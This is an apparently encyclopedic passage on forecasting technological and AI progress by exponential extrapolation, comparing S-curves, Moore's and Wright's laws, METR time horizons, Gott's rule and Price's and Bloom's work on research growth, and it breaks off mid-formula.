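# Exponential extrapolation of technological progress, and whether it sustains the gains from AI and large-scale data

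## What is projected, and the curves that are fitted

Exponential extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that it will keep changing by roughly the same factor in each equal period, as it has in the past. Engineers have projected the number of components on a computer chip this way since the 1960s, and energy analysts do the same for the falling cost of solar power. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters apply the method to the computing power and data that developers use to train systems, to the growing body of scientific work and, since 2025, to the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Small differences in the assumed rate matter a great deal, because a quantity that doubles every few months grows a hundredfold or more within a few years.

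Some forecasters expect the present trend to continue, some expect it to level off, and some expect it to speed up. Others accept that the inputs will keep growing exponentially but think this will produce only steady gains. Much of the disagreement arises because forecasters project different quantities and fit different curves to them.

### Inputs, capability and benefit

"AI progress" can mean growth in any of three linked things. Inputs are the accumulated knowledge, computing power and data that go into making a system. Capability is what the finished system can do, usually on a test. Benefit is what people get out of using it, such as hours saved or a disease treated. A forecast that starts from growing inputs and ends with growing benefits takes two steps, from inputs to capability and from capability to benefit, and the growth rate can change at either step.

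In an early example from computer chips, the Intel executive David House reasoned in 1975 that chip performance would double about every 18 months, because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and smaller transistors used proportionately less power. Transistor counts kept rising, but the relation between size and power broke down in the mid-2000s, so one of House's reasons for projecting performance from transistor counts no longer held.

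In AI, by contrast, projecting capability from the compute trend alone would recently have given too low an estimate. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and so did the length of task that the best systems could complete. In 2024 and 2025, task length grew about tenfold a year, although the cost of compute rose no faster than before. The post's author credits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which then used only a small fraction of the compute, and expects task length to grow more slowly once it uses a large fraction.

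The link between capability and benefit is even weaker. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in 2025. The Indian Express reports that the developers estimated the tools made them about 20% faster, when they were actually 19% slower. METR later judged that the effect had probably become a speed-up of about 20%. Over roughly the same period, METR's own measure of capability rose about sixfold in nine months (METR, 2026). Nobody could have worked out the change in developers' speed from that rise.

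### Four curves

Write *y* for the quantity and *t* for time. Exponential growth is

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

where $y_0$ is the starting value and *T* is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, this is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. A doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, to nearly 11.

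An S-curve starts out like an exponential and ends at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, and $t_m$ is the inflection point, when *y* is half the ceiling and absolute growth is fastest. The relative growth rate is $r(1 - y/K)$, so a quantity grows at 99% of its early rate when it is at 1% of its ceiling, at 90% when it is at 10%, and at half when it reaches the inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts nearly straight, bends gradually and flattens at the ceiling. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that researchers have used such curves to describe technologies whose growth slows as they mature.

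Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that itself shrinks. The hyperbolic form is

$$y(t) = \frac{A}{t^* - t}$$

where *A* sets the scale. The quantity doubles each time the wait until the date $t^*$ halves. If $t^*$ lies eight years off, the next doubling takes four years, the one after it two years, and then one year. On a logarithmic scale the curve bends upward and becomes vertical at $t^*$, where the formula gives infinity. No real quantity gets there, so the formula has to fail at or before that date, and a fitted $t^*$ is at most a sign of when something must give.

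A power law usually relates the quantity to something other than time:

$$y = B x^{a}$$

Doubling *x* multiplies *y* by $2^a$, whatever the starting point. If *a* is 0.5, for instance, doubling *y* requires quadrupling *x*. The exponent is negative for costs and errors, which fall as *x* grows. A power law appears as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. If only the *y* axis is logarithmic, the curve is steep at first and then flattens. Many scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate an AI model's error to its size, training data or computing power, are essentially power laws.

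The exponential and the power law are easy to mistake for each other. If *x* grows exponentially with time, a power law in *x* is also an exponential in time, and plotting *y* on a logarithmic scale against time gives a straight line.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is one of the two best-known regularities of technological progress. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. In the generalised form that Farmer and Lafond (2015) apply to 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, at a rate that depends on the technology.

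In 1936, writing about aeroplanes, Theodore Wright proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output (the total produced so far) doubles. If that percentage is 20%, the 2,000th unit costs 80% as much as the 1,000th, and the 4,000th costs 64% as much.

Moore's law is thus an exponential in time, and Wright's law is a power law in cumulative production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two using cost and production records for 62 technologies. In almost every case, cumulative production had itself grown roughly exponentially, which makes the laws nearly impossible to tell apart. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls by 10% a year, cost also falls by 19% with each doubling, so both laws hold. Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, and the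 errors of both laws grew as they were used to forecast further ahead.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the pace of production changes, because Moore's law has cost falling with time however much is produced, while Wright's law has it falling only as production accumulates. A chart of AI capability against release date is a projection of Moore's kind, since it has no term for money or computing power. Treating capability as a return on effort, as Wright's law would, is arguably more sensible, but it also requires a forecast of the effort. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. AI developers keep changing the design, so applying Wright's law to AI stretches his idea.

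### METR's time horizon

AI capability has no natural unit like dollars or transistors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the time a task takes a skilled human. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a given success rate (50% unless otherwise stated).

To compute it, METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had 170 of them. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds, and another asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable times, somebody estimates the length. An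 AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* now stands for the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. With $\beta$ at 0.86, the 80% horizon is five times shorter, and the system succeeds on about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

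This σ is again the logistic function, but it is a function of task length, so its flattening does not represent progress levelling off over the years. METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) from a line that ran from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the exponential shape is a finding, not an assumption. They add that a horizon, unlike a count of transistors, is a statistical estimate and can be disputed as one.

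METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The 50% success rate is an average over uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

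### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different route and combines many existing tests, or benchmarks, into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The difficulty is that a benchmark measures only a narrow band of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it, and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this with the formula

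$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. In the paper these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count.

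The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single benchmark is a poor guide to the trend because its score cannot exceed 100%. Under the formula, the score follows an S-curve even when the underlying capability rises at a constant rate.

On this scale the best models have improved along a straight line, by about 0.55 of the paper's original units a year. The difference from METR's exponential is mostly one of units. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely ($R^2$ of 0.85), so equal steps in capability correspond to equal multiplications of the horizon. The yearly gain translates into a doubling of the horizon every four to five months. When the index was launched, a gain of five ECI points went with roughly one doubling.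 Reports of steady progress and of explosive progress may therefore describe the same models, and calling growth "exponential" means little without giving the unit. Neither measure shows which unit best tracks benefit.

### One starting point, three windows

After choosing a measure and a curve, a forecaster still has to decide how far back the fit should reach. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, lists a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lists three doubling times, from fits that begin in different years. The number of doublings in a two-year projection is 730 days divided by the doubling time, and the projected horizon is 320 minutes doubled that many times.

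| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Projected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 | about 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.6 | about 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.2 | about 1,600 hours |

At 167 working hours to the month, the figure Kwa and colleagues use, the three answers are less than half a month, a month and a half, and nearly ten months of skilled work. The highest is about 23 times the lowest. All three use the same starting value, data table and assumption of pure exponential growth, so the spread comes entirely from the choice of window.

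The other uncertainties in the table are large but smaller than this. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a little over a factor of four. For the window that begins in 2023, the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 107 to 161 days, so the two-year projection ranges from about 120 to 600 hours.

The starting value has also changed since. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty term that made every success curve too shallow and so inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so by itself it delays any projected milestone by roughly one month on the fastest trend and two on the slowest. An error in the starting value does less damage to an exponential forecast than an error in the growth rate, which compounds.

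The choice of window is partly a statistical question. A long window includes more models, but the estimates for the three earliest are carried over from the older task suite. A short window reflects current methods of building AI but has few data points. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, notes that the 2019–2025 rate, applied to the same model at about five hours, would have implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She already considered her month-old forecasts of software engineering capabilities much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* treats the faster rate as real but temporary. More data points would narrow the estimate for each window, but they would not show whether the cause of the 2024 speed-up will last, and any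 choice of window assumes an answer to that.

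## The case for projecting the trend forward

Forecasters who project the trend forward rarely claim to know what will keep it going. They argue that new methods have replaced exhausted ones many times. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known proponent of this argument. They also argue that anyone who predicts a slowdown should explain why it would come at that particular time, a point the blogger Scott Alexander made in 2026.

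### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and set it out at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He uses "paradigm" to mean one approach to a problem, such as shrinking transistors to make computers more powerful. Progress within each paradigm follows an S-curve, flattening once the approach has exhausted its potential. Then a different approach takes over and growth continues: "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace." He argues that people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line, so they expect change to continue at today's pace.

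Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted how much computing speed 1,000 inflation-adjusted dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They range from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses, through the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, the vacuum-tube computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election, and the transistor machines of the first space launches, to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these five paradigms. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

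The points curve upward even on a logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil thinks the growth rate itself is rising, but the argument for projecting a trend forward requires only that successor technologies keep the growth going.

Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on how the curves are spaced. Suppose a new technology arrives every *D* years, and each has a ceiling *c* times as high as the one before. Adding up the logistic curves gives

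$$y(t) = \sum_n \frac{K c^{n}}{1 + e^{-r(t - nD)}}$$

where *n* numbers the technologies. In a long chain, moving forward by *D* years puts each technology where its predecessor was, but *c* times higher, so $y(t + D) = c\,y(t)$. That is exponential growth with ripples. If *c* is 10 and *D* is ten years, the total doubles about every three years. But if the next technology comes late, growth stalls while everyone waits, and if its ceiling is only twice as high, growth slows. So S-curves alone don't produce an exponential. Something also has to keep the arrivals regular and the ceilings rising by a constant factor.

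Kurzweil's answer is feedback: engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, as chip designers do with computers. In his model, computing power per dollar (*V*) is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers (*W*), and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

$$V = C_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 V$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $dW/dt = C_1 C_2 W$, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too, which is how Kurzweil explains the shrinking doubling times. These results depend on the second equation's assumption that the yearly gain in knowledge is proportional to computing power. If the gain rose only with the square root of computing power, knowledge would grow roughly as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. The formula matches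 Kurzweil's computing record, but this does not test that assumption separately.

Kurzweil anticipated the usual objection that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does when rabbits in a new habitat exhaust their food and space. He replied that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, and that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century.

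Kurzweil also extended the law from computing to technology as a whole. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate. That number is hard to assess because "progress" has no unit, whereas the 49 machines could be compared by speed and price. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating the law as proof that the Singularity, the point at which progress accelerates towards infinity, is inevitable. A record of past machines can't prove that, but it is evidence that growth can continue after one technology reaches its end.

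### Forecasters who called the turn too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander grants that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but adds that "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis." Rather than relying on a law, he cites several forecasts that wrongly assumed a trend was leveling off when they were made.

Alexander gives examples of forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. According to him, birth rates in some countries kept falling at a constant pace, while each new United Nations projection had the fall slow down. He accepts that the fall must stop somewhere, and thinks it may have done so in South Korea in 2025. He also uses a chart by A. E. Hoekstra on solar power. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* had solar deployment levelling off, but it kept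 growing at about the same rate. His leading example is a team from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, which fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in early 2026, shortly before a new model landed well above the curve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) cites the same episode as an example of "exponential blindness", people's tendency to keep underestimating the pace of AI progress.

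These cases show that experts can wrongly conclude that a trend is levelling off and repeat the mistake for years. They do not show how often this happens, because Alexander chose the most memorable misses. His selection leaves out cases like world population, whose growth rate peaked in the 1960s. A forecaster who predicted a slowdown then would have been right.

Alexander does not think people should extrapolate every trend. He thinks it is best to understand the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they forecast an outbreak from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. AI forecasters understand some of the process, such as the cost of data centres, but not why scaling laws hold or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. He therefore argues that anyone who predicts a levelling-off must either present a model of AI progress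 and explain where existing models go wrong, or treat AI as a black box and choose a default for things they know nothing about. His default is Lindy's law, which says that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

He illustrates it with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect to see the second erupt within the hour but not the first, because arriving in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait would be an extraordinary coincidence.

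### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this intuition into a formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose that a trend will last *L* years in all, and that somebody comes across it at a random moment. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Let *T* now stand for the trend's age. The trend lasts at least *t* more years if *L* is at least *T* + *t*, which is the same as saying that the fraction *T*/*L* is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is

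$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

A trend that began in early 2019 is about 7.75 years old in late 2026. Its chance of lasting two more years is 7.75/9.75, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance that it ends by then. Alexander rounds the age to seven years and gets 22%.

The answer depends a good deal on the starting date. The table compares 2019 with 2024 and 2010. METR's time horizons began to rise faster in 2024, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander's follow-up essay, dates modern deep learning to 2010.

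| Trend begins in early | Age in late 2026 | Two more years | Five more years | Ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.75 years | 58% | 35% | 22% |
| 2019 | 7.75 years | 79% | 61% | 44% |
| 2010 | 16.75 years | 89% | 77% | 63% |

The rule therefore does not determine which window to use, or whether a trend will end by slowing down or by speeding up. If the faster growth since 2024 is real, the trend that began in 2019 has already ended, and the chance that the current one ends is 58%. The 20% chance of an ending, calculated from the 2019 start date, includes the chance of a further speed-up, so the chance that AI levels off is lower than 20%.

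"On average" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the median or the mean. Gott's rule gives a *median* remaining life equal to the trend's age, but its mean is infinite because very long lives are too likely for the mean to stay finite. Some versions of Lindy's law concern the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if the mean remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law with a thinner tail than in Gott's rule. If the mean remaining life *equals* the age, the chance of lasting *t* more years is the square of Gott's figure. For the 2019 trend, this gives a 63% chance of lasting two more years. Two reasonable readings of "about as long as it already has" therefore put the chance of the trend ending within two years at 20% (median) and 37% (mean).

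### When the rule holds

Gott's derivation assumes that the observer sees the trend at a random point in its life and knows nothing about how long such trends usually last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) disputes that this is enough. The physicist Carlton Caves points out that in any collection of things under way, half are in the first half of their lives, but that this does not apply to a single member whose age is known. To predict how long that member will last, a forecaster needs to know how long things of its kind tend to last and has to rule out lifetimes shorter than its current age. Caves shows that this gives Gott's formula only if the starting probability of a total lifetime *L* is proportional to $1/L^2$, a distribution with no typical time scale. He concludes that the formula is a good guide only when nobody can identify such a time scale.

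To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. Because dogs have a familiar lifespan, he offered to bet Gott 1,000 dollars on each of the six, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott stood to gain 3,000 dollars on average. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

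Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the rule should work for all 24 together. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) also reports a larger test, on 312 world leaders who were in power the day his 1993 paper appeared and whose outcomes were known. Of these, 295 stayed in power for a further period within his 95% limits. But those limits run from 1/39 of the time already served to 39 times that, so the test is easy to pass. For the 2019 AI trend, they run from about ten weeks to 300 years. The leaders were also chosen without regard to how long they had served, and Caves agrees that the rule works in that case.

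The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful for AI. Gott would not use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin. People don't consult charts of AI capability at random moments either. Many more do so now than in 2019 because the systems have improved so much. If attention grows with a trend, a typical observer sees it late in its life, and the rule overstates how long it has left.

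A better reason for giving weight to the trend's age is uncertainty about its hazard rate, the chance that it will end in the next short interval, given that it has lasted until then. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that older things can have longer futures even if their hazard rates are constant or rising, as long as the rates are unknown. Survival is then evidence that the rate is low. A forecaster who has watched the AI trend survive for nearly eight years can reasonably think it less fragile than it might have seemed in 2019, even if each further year of growth is harder to achieve. This supports a general tilt towards continuation but not the specific figure of 80%, which depends on how uncertain the forecaster initially was about the rate.

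### What a known constraint does to the odds

Critics object that AI is not a black box, since people know that data centres need power and that investors have limited money. Alexander and Gott both accept that forecasts should use such knowledge. For example, Gott's rule gave President Clinton, who had been in office for 127 days, a remaining term of between 3 and 4,953 days. The records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the usual risks of death and defeat narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served another 2,795 days, which was within all three ranges, but nobody who knew about the two-term limit would have used the first.

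Caves's earlier paper of the same title (2000) offers a convenient way to add such knowledge. Gott's rule amounts to a yearly hazard rate of 1/*T*, which is about 13% for a trend 7.75 years old and declines as the trend ages. A known constraint can add to that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a power shortage would by itself end the trend after four years on average, at a constant hazard rate and independently of everything else. The trend would then have a 61% chance of escaping a shortage for two years, and its overall chance of lasting that long would fall from 80% to 48%.

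The rule of projecting a trend forward is most useful before anyone has studied the constraints. Its defenders can argue that it keeps some value afterward, because forecasters tend to see obstacles more clearly than ways around them. For example, engineers know that the size of an atom limits transistors, but an invention that gets around this limit may not exist yet. This is a reason to discount a constraint somewhat, especially if it applies to only one method. It is a weaker reason when the constraint is money or energy, which a successor method would also need.

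### Trends that broke

Airspeed is the best-known counterexample, and Alexander raises it himself. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* shows that records rose by about 16 miles per hour a year from 1903 until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, brought 19 years' worth of progress at once. They then rose by about 129 miles per hour a year until 1976. For more than half a century, propellers, turbojets and other engines had followed one another much as Kurzweil's argument requires. In 1976, after 73 years of records, Gott's rule would have given the trend a 97% chance of continuing for at least two more years, but the records stopped that year at about 2,200 miles per hour.

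One failure at odds of 3% does not refute the rule, but the reason for the failure matters more. Alexander attributes the halt to the limits of the last engine type and to a lack of economic and political will to develop a better one. Kurzweil's model assumes that spending will keep growing, but airspeed shows that progress can stop when nobody has enough reason to pay for the next technology. Alexander thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have forecast this halt. If he is right, the case favours studying the process over applying a rule meant for when we know nothing about it.

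Processor clock speed, the number of basic cycles a chip completes each second, is a more ambiguous case. It rose roughly exponentially for three decades and passed three gigahertz in the early 2000s. Then heat became a problem, for the same reason that House's projection from transistor counts failed, and the fastest desktop chips today run at about six gigahertz. Extrapolations of clock speed from 2003 were therefore badly wrong. But chip makers began putting several processors on one chip, so total computing power per dollar kept growing. Kurzweil had already chosen to measure speed per unit of cost because it includes every kind of improvement.

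Clock speed also shows how easily defenders of the law of accelerating returns can avoid refutation. When a series flattens, they can call it one paradigm and point to a broader series that is still growing. Kurzweil's 49 machines may also be a biased sample. He describes them as famous, and a computer is more likely to become famous if it was fast or cheap for its time. Such selection can make a trend look smoother than it was, but the rise in computing speed is far too large for selection to explain all of it. A more serious bias comes from choosing computing out of all the technologies that someone might have plotted in 1900. Hindcasts on dozens of technologies are therefore a fairer test of extrapolation than any single success.

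The remaining objection is that a successor might not arrive in time. A history of S-curves gives little indication of how long the flat stretches between them last. AI research went through two "winters" of reduced funding and interest, usually dated to the mid-1970s and the years after 1987. Chess programs kept improving through both, so it is debatable whether the winters broke a trend in capability. But the winters do show that enthusiasm for one approach can fade years before a better one appears.

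In reply, Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers what happens if today's language models stop improving with scale. He thinks the laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and growth will then resume where it left off. He also applies Lindy's law to the wait for a discovery as important as the transformer, the 2017 design these models use. Nine years have passed since then, so the median wait is nine more, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. He considers this estimate an upper bound because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

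These two estimates are far apart. The same formula gives about a 5% chance of a discovery on that scale within six months, and about 18% within two years. More researchers could raise those chances, but the increase would have to be enormous to make a delay of a few months likely. Alexander's short delay instead assumes that a suitable proposal already exists, and a laboratory could learn whether it had one only by training a large system that uses it.

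## The case that growth will level off

Growth that depends on people, money or materials must slow once it takes up a large share of them. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this argument in the 1960s about science, which had been growing exponentially since Newton's day. Economists have since added a different reason to expect a slowdown: in many fields, each new step takes more researchers than the last.

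### Price's prediction

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, used a journal that summarised physics papers and found that their total number had grown exponentially between the world wars. He also found that the literature on one branch of mathematics, the theory of determinants and matrices, doubled about every 12 years from 1760 until around 1880 and then grew by a roughly constant number of papers a year. Price thought that a new subject attracts workers in proportion to its activity, and that recruitment stops once the research front has moved elsewhere. One field could therefore slow down while science as a whole kept growing, much as Kurzweil later argued for computing technologies.

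By the 1960s Price had come to think that science as a whole would slow down too. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he put the doubling time of both the literature and the number of scientists at 10 to 15 years. This growth had continued for almost three centuries and had multiplied each by a little under a million. He explained the rate by the way old papers give rise to new ones. An average paper receives about one citation a year and a new paper cites about 12 older ones, so each year should bring roughly one new paper for every 12 that exist, or about 8% growth.

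But publishing more papers also requires more authors and more money for their salaries. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek J. de Solla Price calculated that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would take 66 to 100 years at his rate of one doubling every 10 to 15 years.

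Price believed that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further short of the old trend since about 1950. He reasoned that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, however high the ceiling is. This fits the logistic curve, which takes three of its early doubling times to climb from 11% to 50% of its ceiling. Price therefore expected a "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years after 1950, between 1980 and 1995, though he thought growth in developing countries might keep the world total doubling at its usual rate.

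### Sixty years of further data

Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, thought Price had been right that growth would level off. Price's line for the number of scientific journals, extended to 2000, reached one million, but the world had only about 40,000. However, journals can print more papers each year, so the number of papers can grow much faster than the number of journals.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the papers themselves. They combined four large databases, one of which goes back to 1665, and followed the cumulative number of publications up to 2018. Over the whole period it grew by 4.10% a year, a doubling time of 17.3 years. The rate varied from one era to another:

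| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The literature thus kept doubling every 14 years, within Price's range, through the decades when he expected exponential growth to break down. Between 1952 and 2018 it grew about 26-fold. In an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim also concluded that publications were still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction.

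Bornmann and colleagues also tested a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. For all publications, a single exponential scored 2,019 and a logistic curve 2,206. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve did slightly better, scoring 3,331 against 3,346 for the exponential. But models that let the growth rate change several times did far better than either, with scores below 100. A single logistic curve fitted to three centuries of data is also a weak test for a recent slowdown, because the early data dominate the fit.

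A cumulative total also reacts slowly. If the number of new papers a year had stopped rising in 1990, the total would still have been growing by about 2% a year in 2018. That is far enough below 5% for the slowdown to be visible, but one that began in the 2010s might not be. Microsoft Academic, one of the databases, finds papers by searching publishers' websites, so it may miss older work, which would make recent growth look faster than it was.

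Price's exception for developing countries could explain why the world total did not level off, but the British figures make this less convincing. Growth in the United Kingdom's publications slowed from 8.65% a year to 6.42% after 1983, about when Price expected trouble in the leading scientific countries, but was still faster than worldwide growth. Price was right that science could not outgrow the population forever, but he placed the ceiling too low or too early.

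### Papers are not knowledge

Scientific knowledge may not have grown at the same rate as the literature, because scientists can divide one result among several papers and papers differ enormously in importance. The measured growth rate also depends on what is counted. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted the older works that scientists cite and found growth of 8–9% a year in the most recent period, up to 2012. Their count of papers in one database, Web of Science, gave 2.96% a year for 1980–2012. The first rate implies a doubling every eight or nine years and the second a doubling every 24. Counting cited works leaves out papers that nobody cites, so it is at best an indirect measure of output.

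The number of papers may be growing simply because there are more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, which found that individuals now appear on more papers but with more co-authors. When adjusted for co-authorship, the number of papers per scientist had not risen overall, and had mostly declined. A count of papers may therefore measure effort more than results.

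Price suggested two ways to convert the number of scientists or papers into a more meaningful measure. He found that about half of all papers come from a small core of authors, roughly the square root of the total number. Among a million scientists, that core would be 1,000 people, and he guessed that they would produce 70–80% of the important work. If the number of scientists doubles every 14 years, the core doubles every 28. Price also conjectured that a field's stature grows with the logarithm of its number of authors or journals, so that exponential growth in numbers brings only linear growth in stature. The same record can thus represent fast exponential growth, exponential growth at half the rate, or steady linear progress, and the count of papers doesn't show which is right.

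### More researchers for the same growth

A better test compares research effort with a result that people can measure independently, such as the number of components on a chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for several industries, products and firms. They define

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

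The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so it includes equipment and other costs as well as people. If research productivity stays constant, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth.

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, because chip makers increased their research enough to offset an equal fall in research productivity. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that effective research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. That was not enough to offset a 41-fold fall in research productivity, so growth in economic productivity fell by nearly half.

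A steady exponential can therefore hide rapid growth in the effort needed to sustain it. Suppose 1,000 researchers double chip density every two years, and research productivity halves every decade. Keeping up that pace takes 2,000 researchers after ten years, 4,000 after twenty and 16,000 after forty, but density plotted on a logarithmic scale follows a straight line the whole time.

To see what happens when effort stops growing, let *y* be density, *N* the number of researchers and *g* the growth rate of density. A common model is

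$$g = k N y^{-b}$$

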